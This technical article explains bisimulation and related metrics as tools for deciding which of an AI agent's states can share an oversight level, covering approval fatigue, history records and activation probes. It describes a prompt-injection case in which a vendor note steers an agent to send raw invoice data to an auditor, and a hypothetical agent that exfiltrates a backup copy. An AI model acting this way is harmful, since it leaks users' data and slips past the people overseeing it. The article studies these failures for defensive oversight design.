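# Behavioral equivalence metrics for deciding whether two agent states need the same oversight

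## States, oversight levels and the two ways to group wrongly

A behavioral equivalence metric measures how much two states of an agent differ in behavior, regardless of how the states look. When the metric is zero, the agent's conduct or its results are the same from both states, and for many purposes we can treat them as one state. Computer scientists first developed this kind of equivalence for concurrent processes, which are programs that run side by side. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, then used it to shrink problems that had too many states to solve.

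People who supervise AI agents also have too many states to assess one by one. An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to act, such as by running code, editing files or sending messages, and one working session may contain hundreds of these steps. For each step, the overseer picks an oversight level, which is how closely to check it. The lowest level is to log the step and move on. A higher level is to review a sample of such steps afterwards, and the highest is to hold the action until someone approves it. The overseer must repeatedly decide whether two states of one agent may share an oversight level. Three formal criteria are relevant to this decision. Bisimulation metrics compare the consequences that follow from the two states, policy similarity metrics compare the agent's actions in them, and value equivalence compares their worth.

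### Why steps have to share levels

Approving every agent action becomes less practical as the steps multiply. This is one likely reason why, in the customer traffic studied in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Almost all of those approvals would also go to steps that someone could have undone, since a model classified only 0.8% of the actions as irreversible.

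People also stop reading permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so an experiment in the same announcement is better evidence. In the coding sessions of 1,053 paid testers, the organizers replaced one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than a real owner would, and Anthropic published the numbers to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check. The decline within a session is harder to explain by either of these facts.

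The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. Even checking every step this way involves grouping, because the check sorts calls into those that run and those it blocks. Anthropic also still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Two groups are not always enough. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agent platforms that have moved beyond a yes or no. Amazon's, for example, has one tier in which the user confirms an action and another in which the user takes back control and can change the action's details.

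### Three things that "state" can mean

Whether two states are alike depends on what one counts as the state. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, give a standard formal picture of an agent built on a large language model. The environment has a true state, such as the contents of a database, which the agent never sees directly. What it gets at each step is an *observation*: a user's message, a screen, a tool's output. The *history* is the whole sequence of observations $o$ and actions $a$ up to the present step $t$:

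$$h_t = (o_0, a_0, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

Abichandani and colleagues take this history as the agent's state, because a language model's next move is a function of the conversation so far. A third candidate is the *internal state*, which is whatever the agent itself carries at that step, either its stored memory or the activations of its network (the numbers its units compute).

An overseer who groups states by observation will merge too much, because many different situations can produce the same observation, a problem known as observation aliasing. Grouping by exact history merges too little, because long histories hardly ever repeat word for word. Nearly every step would end up in its own group, and the overseer would save no effort. A distance is useful here because it can count two different histories as close.

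The overseer can also see less than the agent. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents and file systems, 31 of 290 reports involved approval prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the files. A prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it means approving any code inside the script.

### Decision processes, value and distance

The criteria all rest on a mathematical model called the Markov decision process. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2004) defines the finite version, which has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. Each pair of state and action has a *reward*, a number scaled to lie between 0 and 1 in the paper, and a probability of moving to each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. If the agent sees only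 observations and not the state itself, the process is partially observable, but treating the history as the state, as above, turns it back into an ordinary Markov decision process.

A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. The rule may be random, as it usually is for language models. The *value* of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

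$$V^{\pi}(s) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s, \pi\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 two steps later. An overseer can replace the reward with a *harm signal*, a number for each step that measures the damage the overseer cares about. The mathematics stays the same because the formula doesn't require $r_t$ to be something the agent wants.

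The distance from a state to itself should be zero, the distance between two states should be the same in both directions, and going from $s$ to $u$ through $t$ should never be shorter than going directly. A function with these properties is a *pseudometric* (Ferns and colleagues write "semimetric"). Unlike an ordinary distance, a pseudometric can be zero between two different states, which is what grouping requires.

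Ferns and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no test of exact equivalence is fragile because it requires transition probabilities to agree exactly. In practice those probabilities are estimates, so a tiny error is enough to separate two states that are the same for every practical purpose. With a distance, one can instead pick a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and cluster states that lie within $\varepsilon$ of each other. However, if $s$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $t$, and $t$ within $\varepsilon$ of $u$, then $s$ and $u$ may still be as much as $2\varepsilon$ apart, so a group built by repeatedly adding any state close to an existing member can end up holding very different states.

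### False merges and false splits

A *false merge* groups two states that need different oversight, and a *false split* separates two states that need the same oversight.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes how a false merge comes about. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has allowed the tool and approved the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable, so only the earlier steps distinguish this request from harmless ones.

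They tested how well people catch such requests by having 80 volunteers each make 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests, using one of four interfaces. With a conventional prompt, participants approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action lowered this to 43.3%. When the interface also showed the user's original restriction and a full log of events, participants still approved 32.5%, even though all the evidence was on the screen. A fourth design, which joined the relevant events into a single statement, reached 24.2%, though with only 20 people per interface the gap between the last two could be chance. The history therefore helps people tell the cases apart, but reading it takes time. The median decision took 16.3 seconds with the conventional prompt and 38.6 seconds with the log.

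The two errors are not equally serious. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) assigns penalties to the errors of a simulated guard that decides which of a coding agent's actions a person reviews. The penalty is 1 for a needless review, 5 for letting through an action that needed approval, and 50 for letting through one that should never run. These values are chosen, but they show how unequal the errors can be. Suppose a group of states contains only safe actions and actions of the worst kind. Reviewing them all gives a lower expected penalty than letting them all through once more than about 2% are of the worst kind, because 2% of 50 roughly equals 98% of 1. With a penalty of 5 instead of 50, the threshold is about 17%.

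Splitting whenever in doubt and sending the doubtful cases to review can let more dangerous actions through, as Turan shows in a simulation. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one. Sending all 125 test actions to this reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending 64% of the actions let 42% through. The result follows directly from the assumed fatigue, and no human reviewers took part, but Anthropic's testers also got worse. False splits that send harmless steps to review therefore waste the reviewer's time and use up attention needed for dangerous steps later.

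Both definitions assume a fact about what oversight a state needs, but reviewers may disagree about it. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions in the role of three reviewers with different temperaments. The three agreed only moderately; the pragmatic one marked 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Whether a merge is false depends partly on how much risk the overseer will accept, and someone has to settle that before measuring any distances.

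A correctly grouped set of states can also be given the wrong level of oversight. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote standing rules for whole categories of consequence. Every action in the private-data category overstepped what the task required, so a single rule, "never", would have suited them all. Only 10 of 35 participants chose it, while 23 chose "ask". Across all categories, 148 overreaching actions went ahead under the written rules, and users had personally approved 133 of them.

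### What makes a level fit

In the European Commission's text of the EU AI Act, *Article 14* requires oversight measures for high-risk AI systems to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people overseeing a system must be able to detect anomalies, override its output and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without thinking. An approval step that people click through by reflex would be hard to reconcile with that last requirement.

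The article does not apply yet. An amending law of 8 July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, with the rest still in development.

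Article 14 applies to whole systems, and many agents will fall outside the high-risk class. Its three considerations still carry over fairly naturally to single states. Risk becomes the harm that can follow from the state, autonomy becomes how far the agent will go before anyone checks it again, and context includes whether a mistake is recoverable. Two states that match on all three can share an oversight level.

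### Three states behind one screen

Deletion is a good test case because its harm depends heavily on context. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files than to grant other requests, and 82.2% were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. One interviewee relied on backups and Git, which keeps earlier versions of files, to make mistakes recoverable.

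Suppose an agent reaches a "confirm deletion" screen in three states, A, B and C. In each state, it confirms, the files disappear, and it earns a task reward of 1.

| State | Backup exists? | Harm from deleting | Next action | Task reward of next action | Harm from next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0 | stop | 0 | 0 |
| B | no | 1 | stop | 0 | 0 |
| C | yes | 0 | send the backup copy outside | 0 | 1 |

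Every case ends after the second action. With a discount factor of 0.9, the task value is $1 + 0.9 \times 0 = 1$ in all three. The screen and the agent's next action are also the same, so an overseer who compared the states by screen, next action or task value would put all three in one group.

Grouping A with B is plainly a false merge, because deleting with a backup needs a log entry, while deleting the only copy needs someone's approval first. Grouping A with C is more arguable, because the deletion in C is just as harmless as in A, and an overseer who resets the level at every step could stop the sending when it comes. That works only if the overseer can recognize the sending at that point, which the invoice case gives reason to doubt. The example assumes that a level, once set, also covers later steps, so C needs closer checking than A.

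A and B differ in a fact about the world, which appears in the history only if the agent made the backup or checked for one. A and C agree on that fact. If their histories were also identical and the policy depended only on the history, the agent would be equally likely to send the copy from either state. So either something earlier in the history differs, such as an instruction in a document the agent read, or the agent's internal state contains something that the log does not.

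## Recording enough history to keep task phases apart

Bisimulation metrics, policy similarity and value equivalence all compare recorded states, so they can't detect a difference that the record leaves out. Let $\phi$ be the rule that turns a history into a record, which may keep only the latest screen, the last five steps, or everything. The distance between two histories $h$ and $h'$ is then $d(\phi(h), \phi(h'))$. If both histories produce the same record, this distance is zero, because the distance from a point to itself is zero in every pseudometric. More data or a better estimate of $d$ can't change that. If the record keeps only the latest screen, the distance between any two of A, B and C from the deletion example is therefore zero under every criterion.

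Such a record easily loses the *task phase*, meaning how far the task has progressed, insofar as that changes what should or will happen next. The resulting error can also spread. *Cross-Rollout Bellman Closure for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains agents with a map much like $\phi$. The method merges several attempts at one task wherever the map gives the same key, then passes evidence about success backward along the merged paths. A point can therefore gain evidence from attempts that never visited it, which helps when data are scarce. But if one key covers two phases, the error also distorts the values of earlier points.

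### What the block assumption rules out

Much of the research on learning bisimulation distances from images assumes a *block Markov decision process*. In this model, a hidden state $s$ produces an observation $o$ with probability $q(o \mid s)$, and no observation can come from two different states:

$$q(o \mid s) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ q(o \mid s') > 0 \quad \Longrightarrow \quad s = s'$$

The observations therefore fall into separate blocks, one for each hidden state, so in principle a single observation is enough to tell which state produced it. This assumption suits a robot filmed against changing backgrounds, where thousands of different images may show the same arm position and the learner has to find out that they are equivalent to avoid false splits. But it excludes the false merges that come from observation aliasing, which are the ones that matter for task phases. The "confirm deletion"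 screen violates the assumption because the same screen appears whether or not a backup exists.

Treating the whole history as the observation can restore the assumption if the history determines the hidden state. It does if the agent made the backup itself, the log shows that the backup succeeded, and nobody else can touch the copy. If a colleague may have since removed the backup, even a perfect log gives only a probability that it still exists, and the overseer has to choose a level of oversight that accounts for both possibilities.

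### One cabinet, two phases

Researchers often train language-model agents in ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent gets a written goal, reads a text description at each step and picks a command. *Gated-BEPO* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to show how aliasing misleads a training method. In the example, the agent must put a mug in a cabinet, and it may reach the cabinet before fetching the mug or while carrying it. The text describes the location and the visible objects but not what the agent is holding, so both visits can produce the same observation.

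Suppose the recorded attempts contain three actions at this observation: putting the mug in the cabinet, leaving to fetch it, and a wrong move that leads to failure. The training method GraphGPO merges the two visits and scores each action by its shortest route to success. Immediate success scores 1, each further step multiplies the score by 0.1, and failure scores 0. The credit for an action is its score minus the average of the three. Yan and colleagues' method, Gated-BEPO, scores each action by the average value of what followed it and uses a discount factor of 0.95 per step instead of 0.1. If fetching the mug takes one extra step and then always succeeds, the credits are as follows.

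| Action at the cabinet | What follows | Credit by shortest route | Credit by average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| put the mug in | success | +0.63 | +0.35 |
| leave to fetch the mug | success, later | −0.27 | +0.30 |
| wrong move | failure | −0.37 | −0.65 |

An agent without the mug has to fetch it, but the shortest-route method penalizes fetching because visits from the later phase finished in one step. Averaging corrects the sign in this case, but it still doesn't distinguish visits from the two phases.

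The cabinet is a constructed example, but Yan and colleagues also ran GraphGPO in ALFWorld with two kinds of record. When the method merged steps by their raw text, it barely learned. When the record also included the agent's location, what it held, what it had seen and which commands were available, it reached 92.7% success. This is good evidence that the choice of record can determine whether a method works, although shortest-route scoring is unusually sensitive to aliasing. Gated-BEPO, by contrast, reached 93.2% on raw text with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

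Averaging is less reassuring for an overseer because it can hide rare harmful visits. Suppose one visit in a hundred to the deletion screen lacks a backup. The average harm at that screen is then 0.01, so every visit looks nearly harmless. With the penalties in Turan's simulation, reviewing the whole group is worthwhile only when average harm is above about 0.02, so all of these deletions would go ahead. Once the record shows whether a backup exists, the same visits form two groups, with harm 0 and harm 1.

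### How much history changes the estimates

Methods like these train an agent by letting it attempt the same task several times and comparing how the attempts end. One of them, GiGPO, compares steps that share the same current observation. He, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, point out that such steps may have different histories, so the comparison can credit an action for progress that the agent made earlier. Their own method, HGPO, sorts steps into nested groups. For a step at time $t$, let

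$$C_k(t) = (o_{t-k}, \ldots, o_{t-1}, o_t)$$

be the current observation together with the $k$ before it. The group $G_k$ contains all steps with the same $C_k$, so each group lies inside the one before:

$$G_0 \supseteq G_1 \supseteq \cdots \supseteq G_K$$

$G_0$ is GiGPO's group. $K$ is the number of earlier steps that the agent keeps in its memory, two or four in these experiments.

In a pilot study, He and colleagues grouped steps that match on everything the agent remembers, used the estimates from these groups as the standard, and measured how far estimates from coarser comparisons differed from it. Comparing by current observation alone gave clearly biased estimates, and comparing whole attempts gave worse ones. The standard is noisy because fully matched groups are small. Two fully matched steps may also belong to different task phases, because the agent no longer remembers, for example,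 an object it moved ten steps ago.

Full matches are also scarce. The table shows the share of steps that had at least one other step to compare with when the agent had a memory of four steps. WebShop is a simulated shopping site where the agent must find and buy a product that fits an instruction.

| Earlier observations that must match | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 90% |
| 1 | 77% | 59% |
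| 2 | 54% | 40% |
| 3 | 34% | 21% |
| 4 | 19% | 9% |

Training on the fully matched steps alone failed. HGPO instead averages the estimates from all levels, weighting level $k$ in proportion to $k+1$ so that longer matches count for more. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model and a memory of two steps, success on ALFWorld tasks in unfamiliar rooms rose from 84.8% under GiGPO to 90.2% under HGPO, and success on WebShop rose from 66.5% to 71.5%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the average gain was under one percentage point. He and colleagues attribute the smaller model's larger gain to its longer, more roundabout attempts, which give the same observation more varied histories.

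Removing the history-based groups from HGPO tests their value more directly. Success in ALFWorld's unfamiliar rooms fell by 5.0 points with a two-step memory and by 3.3 with a four-step memory. On WebShop, it fell by 3.4 points with the four-step memory but rose by 1.7 with the two-step one. When He and colleagues shifted more weight to long matches, success in the unfamiliar rooms dropped from 92.1% to 86.8% with a four-step memory, probably because averages over very small groups are unreliable. They argue formally that the mixture balances bias against noise, but the argument assumes that longer matches are less biased and that errors at different levels are uncorrelated. The second assumption is doubtful because nested groups share many steps.

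All these methods group steps to train an agent, so they measure errors in expected return, not expected harm. States A and B have the same task return, so merging them causes no error in training, but an overseer who merges them may lose the only copy of a file. A small gain from history in these experiments therefore doesn't show that an overseer could ignore history.

### Fewer peers with every distinction

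Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization*, also counted steps that had nothing to be compared with. In ALFWorld, these fell from 36.2% of steps early in training to 34.2% later and 30.2% later still. From He and colleagues' table, the share works out to only 3% when the current observation alone must match, and 23% when one earlier observation must match too. Fang and colleagues' figures are probably higher because they match on a richer state description; they say such descriptions include task and action history.

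A step without a peer gives a training method no signal. An overseer has no past cases that directly show the step's risk, so the cautious response is to review it. Suppose the overseer wants to be 95% sure that fewer than 2% of the steps in a group cause harm. This takes 149 independent reviews if every reviewed step is harmless, because $0.98^{149}$ is just under 0.05. If the group is split in two, reaching the same assurance for each half takes 298 reviews in total, even if harm is equally common in both. Real logs may hold far more than the eight attempts per task in these experiments, but real tasks also repeat less exactly.

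One way around the shortage is to count similar steps as partial peers. Fang and colleagues compare the wording of two observations and give each a weight proportional to $e^{\text{sim}/0.1}$, where sim is the text similarity, so increasing the similarity by 0.1 multiplies the weight by about 2.7. With the smaller model, this and a second change, which adjusts for task difficulty, raised ALFWorld success from 85.2% under GiGPO to 90.6%. Copying this method for oversight without changes would be unwise, because "backup found" and "no backup found" share most of their words. Text similarity reduces false splits, but it can bring back the false merges that the history was meant to prevent.

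Another way is to record what the history has achieved and drop the steps themselves. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, describe two visits to the same ALFWorld countertop, both with empty hands. On one of them, the agent had already picked up a target object and moved it. Recording what the agent holds would separate the two visits to the cabinet but not these. Their method therefore matches steps on three things:

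$$g = (h(s),\, C,\, F)$$

Here $h(s)$ is a short summary of the current situation, $C$ lists the task requirements the agent has already made progress on, and $F$ lists those the task's rules now make possible. The method first looks for exact matches on the summary. If these don't provide evidence about both actions being compared, it uses a coarser summary but leaves $C$ and $F$ unchanged. An overseer could likewise discard surface detail before information about the task phase.

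The measured benefit is modest. In four settings with Qwen2.5 models, success rates were 0.47 to 1.46 percentage points higher than GraphGPO's, and each gain was smaller than GraphGPO's own spread across three training runs. On WebShop with the newer Qwen3 models, the gains were 3.96 and 5.16 points. Matching on the summary and progress together gave a higher average than matching on either alone in all four settings that tested this. However, the WebShop version takes its progress information from the program that scores the task, which measures how well a product fits the request. An overseer of real work seldom has such a program and would have to define and detect progress separately.

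### Reading the phase from activations

If the log has too little history to identify the task phase, an overseer might try to read the phase from the agent's activations with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a fact from a network's activations. This works only if the activations encode the phase. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, tested whether agents that learn from reward come to represent the state of their task.

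The tasks are finite automata, machines with a handful of states that change state as symbols arrive. In the simplest task, parity, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. At each step, the agent picks the symbol with probability one half, and otherwise the symbol is random. The agent sees every symbol but never the state. It earns 1 if the episode ends in an accepting state and 0 otherwise. The full history always determines the state, so the block assumption holds for histories, but it remains open whether the network infers the state from them.

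Because the automaton is known, Allchin can compute the best possible chance of success from state $q$ with $r$ steps left:

$$V(q,r) = p \max_a V(\delta(q,a), r-1) + (1-p)\, E_a\!\left[V(\delta(q,a), r-1)\right]$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the agent picks the symbol, $\delta(q,a)$ is the state that follows $q$ after symbol $a$, and $E_a$ averages over random symbols. With no steps left, $V$ is 1 in an accepting state and 0 elsewhere. The *oracle-normalized reward* is the agent's success rate divided by the optimal value $V$ at the start, so perfect play scores 1. The correction matters because even random play scores 0.67 on parity.

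The probe then predicts the true state at each step. Its score is the share of the possible improvement it achieves over always guessing the most common state. If that guess is right 40% of the time and the probe is right 70% of the time, the score is 0.5. Allchin counts an average below 0.5 as a failure. The same kind of network reached near-perfect accuracy when trained directly to predict the state, so a failure means that learning from reward did not produce a readable state, not that the network was too small.

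The clearest pattern is that *permutation automata* failed the probe test more often than other automata did (86 of 103, compared with 20 of 50). Switching to a more flexible probe left 103 of the 106 failures in place. In a permutation automaton, no symbol takes two different states to the same next state. A light switch that flips with every press is one example. Knowing whether the light is on requires the starting position and the number of presses, whereas with separate "on" and "off" buttons, the last press is enough.

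These figures don't mean that most capable agents lose track of their tasks, because Allchin chose the sample to include many hard automata, and most agents that failed the probe test also performed badly. The median oracle-normalized reward of the 106 that failed was 0.48, and only 2 reached 0.85. Allchin also derived automata from seven real process logs for tasks such as procurement, loan applications and hospital billing. None was a permutation automaton, and agents learned all seven. Ordinary workflows may be more like the separate buttons than the flipping switch, though a barcode checksum did produce the failure.

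You also can't tell from poor performance whether the probe can read the phase. Among nine tasks on which agents did visibly badly, the probe's accuracy ranged from 3 to 65 percentage points above the simple guess. Even when the probe can read a state, the agent may not use it to choose actions. On one task, Allchin edited the activations to represent a different state and checked whether the agent's action changed as it should. Across five training runs, it did in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for random edits of the same size.

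Revealing the state occasionally helped a great deal. In a task with five states, Allchin added a symbol to each step that revealed the state 10% of the time and was noise otherwise. Oracle-normalized reward rose from 0.50 to 0.90, and the probe's advantage over the simple guess rose from 14 to 38 percentage points. Also training the agent to predict the added symbol raised these figures to 0.93 and 47 points. The comparison is small, with three training runs without the informative symbol and five with it, but the lesson is easy to apply. A tool that regularly prints "backup verified: yes" gives both the agent and the overseer up-to-date information about the phase.

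As a preliminary check, Allchin also tested Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, which had to act without writing out any reasoning. Even after direct training to predict the state, they achieved only 13% to 25% of the possible improvement over chance on the harder counting tasks at 24 steps, down from 48% to 62% at 8 steps. Larger models did no better at 24 steps. These models are small by late 2026 standards, and an agent that can write notes may keep its count there, where it can be logged.

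An overseer who relies on a probe therefore needs another way to determine the phase. Training the probe requires examples with known phases, so someone must track the phase independently at least once. If the probe fails, the phase still affects what the agent's action will do, whether or not the agent represents it. Clustering steps by their activations has the same problem, because it can't separate phases that the activations don't distinguish.

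### Choosing the record

One procedure is to start with a short record and lengthen it only where this changes the predictions:

1. Group past steps by current observation, and estimate the expected future harm for each action in each group.
2. Split each group by the observation and action just before.
3. Keep a split if the harm estimates differ by more than the chosen tolerance and by more than chance would explain. Otherwise undo it.
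4. Repeat with longer histories until further splits no longer change the estimates.

In symbols, let $H$ be the discounted sum of future harm signals, and let $C_k$ now include the actions as well as the observations. The procedure stops when

$$\left| E[H \mid C_{k+1}, a] - E[H \mid C_k, a] \right| \le \varepsilon$$

for every action $a$ and every history the agent is likely to meet. Where a subgroup is too small to judge, the overseer can give it the strictest oversight level that any of its sibling groups needs. The estimates also depend on the agent's later behavior, so a new version of the agent calls for a new check.

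This stopping rule can fail, as the parity task shows. If the symbols are random, an overseer needs the complete sequence to tell whether the total count is even, and seeing only the last symbol or the last five doesn't help. An overseer who extends the history one step at a time therefore sees no change in the predictions and stops immediately. The same problem arises in practice with a command that toggles a safety lock. Testing a few much longer histories before stopping is therefore worthwhile, and logging the lock's actual position after each command is better still.

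The alternative is to track the phase explicitly with a task automaton. Zhang, Zhou and Kan (2026) do this for robots in *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning*. They write the task as a formula in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events, and update it at every step so that it contains only what remains to be done. The recorded state is the pair $(s, \varphi)$, where $s$ is the environment state and $\varphi$ is the remaining formula. If a robot must visit a yellow, a black, a white and a red area in that order, the formula passes through five phases, including completion, however long the robot takes. The record stays short, and steps in the same phase remain comparable even when their histories differ.

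For the deletion example, an overseer could write

$$\neg\,\text{delete} \;\; \mathsf{U} \;\; \text{backup verified}$$

which means "no deletion until someone has verified the backup". Before the verification, the formula remains open. Afterwards, it is satisfied. The same "confirm deletion" screen then produces two different records, which separates A from B as long as the verification is accurate and the backup stays in place. The method also copes with toggles, because the automaton carries the current position forward and doesn't need to reconstruct it from old steps.

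The automaton's weak point is its event detectors. Someone has to write them, and one that mistakes a failed backup for a finished one assigns the agent to the wrong phase without warning. The formula also covers only events that someone thought to include, which in the invoice case would need to include "raw rows copied into the outgoing file". It therefore makes sense to use the automaton for known phases and to test within each phase whether a longer history still changes the expected harm. Both methods may miss state C, because an agent that plans to send the backup copy outside may not yet have done anything that a log would show.

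## Comparing states by their consequences: bisimulation metrics

Once the record separates the task phases, the overseer needs a rule for when two recorded states count as alike. Bisimulation is such a rule, based only on consequences. Two states are bisimilar if every step possible from one has a matching step from the other, and matching steps lead to states that are also bisimilar. In *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes*, Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2023) credit the idea to Robin Milner and David Park, who worked on concurrent processes around 1980. Larsen and Skou extended it to probabilistic processes in 1991, and Givan, Dean and Greig adapted it to Markov decision processes in 2003 by adding rewards.

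### Same sequences, different choices

The lecture notes *Equivalences of concurrent programs* explain the idea with two vending machines. The first takes a euro, lets the customer choose tea or coffee, and hands over the drink. The second selects tea or coffee itself when it takes the euro, and then only the button for that drink works. Both machines allow the same two sequences of actions: euro, tea, collect; and euro, coffee, collect. *Topics in Concurrency* (Winskel, 2019) calls such processes trace equivalent because they can perform the same sequences of actions, or traces.

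They are not bisimilar, though. The second machine can take the coin and move to a state where only tea is left. If the machines were bisimilar, the first would have to match this step, but taking a coin always leads it to the state where both buttons work. These two states would then have to be bisimilar too, yet only one of them offers coffee. Noll and Thiemann (2025) point out in *Concurrency Theory* that trace equivalence can overlook deadlocks. Here, a customer who drinks only coffee may get stuck at the second machine but never at the first.

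An agent's logs may not show the same difference. Suppose an agent publishes software through two release systems. In one, it runs "start release" and can then either publish or roll back. In the other, the start command determines which of the two will follow. Over many runs, both logs contain "start, publish" and "start, roll back". An overseer can hold the publishing step for approval in the first system, but doing so in the second may leave the release stuck halfway, so approval has to come before the start.

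For a Markov decision process, the exact relation has two conditions. States $s$ and $t$ are bisimilar if, for every action $a$ and every group $C$ of bisimilar states,

$$r(s,a) = r(t,a) \quad \text{and} \quad P(C \mid s,a) = P(C \mid t,a)$$

Two states in the same group must have the same reward and the same chance of landing in each group. This definition depends on the groups it has to produce, so an algorithm finds them by starting with all states in one group, splitting any group whose members differ in reward or in their chance of reaching some group, and repeating until nothing splits. The first split can only come from the rewards. If every reward is the same, all states stay together, however different their futures look to a person.

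### From a relation to a distance

The exact relation treats a difference in harm of 0.001 just like a difference of 1. The metric of Ferns and colleagues measures the size of the difference instead. In the unweighted form from Ferns, Castro and colleagues (2006), in *Methods for Computing State Similarity in Markov Decision Processes*, with $\gamma$ as the discount factor, it is the function $d$ that satisfies

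$$d(s,t) = \max_{a}\Big(\,|r(s,a)-r(t,a)| + \gamma\, W_d\big(P(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P(\cdot \mid t,a)\big)\Big)$$

The first term is the difference in immediate reward. The second is the discounted distance between where the action leads from each state, and the maximum picks the action on which the two states differ most. The result is zero exactly when the states are bisimilar. The original version weights the two terms. Using the usual weights, $1-\gamma$ and $\gamma$, multiplies every distance by $1-\gamma$ and keeps it from exceeding 1.

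An action can have several possible outcomes, so the second term has to compare probability distributions. $W_d$, the *Wasserstein distance* (also known as the Kantorovich metric), measures how much probability has to move between states, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Each amount moved from state $x$ to state $y$ is multiplied by $d(x,y)$, and $W_d$ is the smallest possible sum of these products. Suppose a backup command produces a complete backup with probability 0.9 from state $s$ and 0.7 from state $t$, and a broken one otherwise. If the complete and broken outcomes are 1 apart, 0.2 of probability has to move a distance of 1, so $W_d$ is 0.2. If they are 0.5 apart, $W_d$ is 0.1.

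Total variation is a simpler measure that adds up the differences in probability and ignores how far apart the states are. If two commands gave the same result with different time stamps, total variation would put them as far apart as possible, whereas $W_d$ would be zero because the stamped states are bisimilar. Ferns and colleagues tried a version that first groups bisimilar states together, but it also worked poorly on a 5-by-5 grid. With a discount factor of 0.9, it went abruptly from merging no states to merging all of them as the tolerance rose, which would leave an overseer with hardly any useful setting in between.

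The formula for $d$ contains $d$ itself, so one solves it by iteration. The first estimate is a distance of zero for every pair, and putting each estimate into the right-hand side gives the next one. *A Foundational Theory of Quantitative Abstraction* (Anwer, López-Rubio and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof that this converges. The proof compares two candidate distances that differ by at most $\delta$ on every pair of states. The reward terms are the same under both. The transport term is the smallest average distance that any transport plan achieves. Each plan's average changes by at most $\delta$, so the smallest average does too. Multiplying by $\gamma$ leaves a difference of at most $\gamma\delta$. Each round therefore multiplies the remaining error by at most $\gamma$, so there is only one solution and every starting point leads to it. With a discount factor of 0.9, 44 rounds bring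 the error below 1% of its initial size.

Each round takes a lot of computation because it requires solving a transport problem for every action and every pair of states. The work grows slightly faster than the fourth power of the number of states, so doubling the states multiplies it by more than 16. In the experiments of Ferns, Castro and colleagues, the exact computation took 17 minutes for a robot problem with 64 states and failed to finish for a grid with 100. Estimating each transition from ten random samples took less computation and produced groups that were almost as good. It handled 196 states in about 40 minutes. Even with today's much faster computers, an agent has far too many possible histories for any table of pairs, so practical methods learn an approximation from data.

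### All possible actions, or only this agent's

The maximum in the formula covers every available action, including those the agent would never take. Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, considers this desirable for guaranteeing safe behavior but too pessimistic for many other purposes. The formula also compares actions by their labels. In one of Castro's examples, the best action is $a$ in one state and $b$ in the other, and both states have the same optimal value, yet the distance between them equals that value. This problem is common for computer-using agents, because "click the left button" may mean "confirm" in one window and "cancel" in another.

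Castro's *on-policy* version drops the maximum and follows a given policy $\pi$:

$$d^{\pi}(s,t) = |r^{\pi}_s - r^{\pi}_t| + \gamma\, W_{d^{\pi}}\big(P^{\pi}_s,\, P^{\pi}_t\big)$$

Here $r^{\pi}_s$ is the average immediate reward in $s$ when the policy chooses the action, and $P^{\pi}_s$ is the resulting distribution over next states. Action labels no longer matter, because the metric compares the rewards and next states that result from whatever the agent does in each state.

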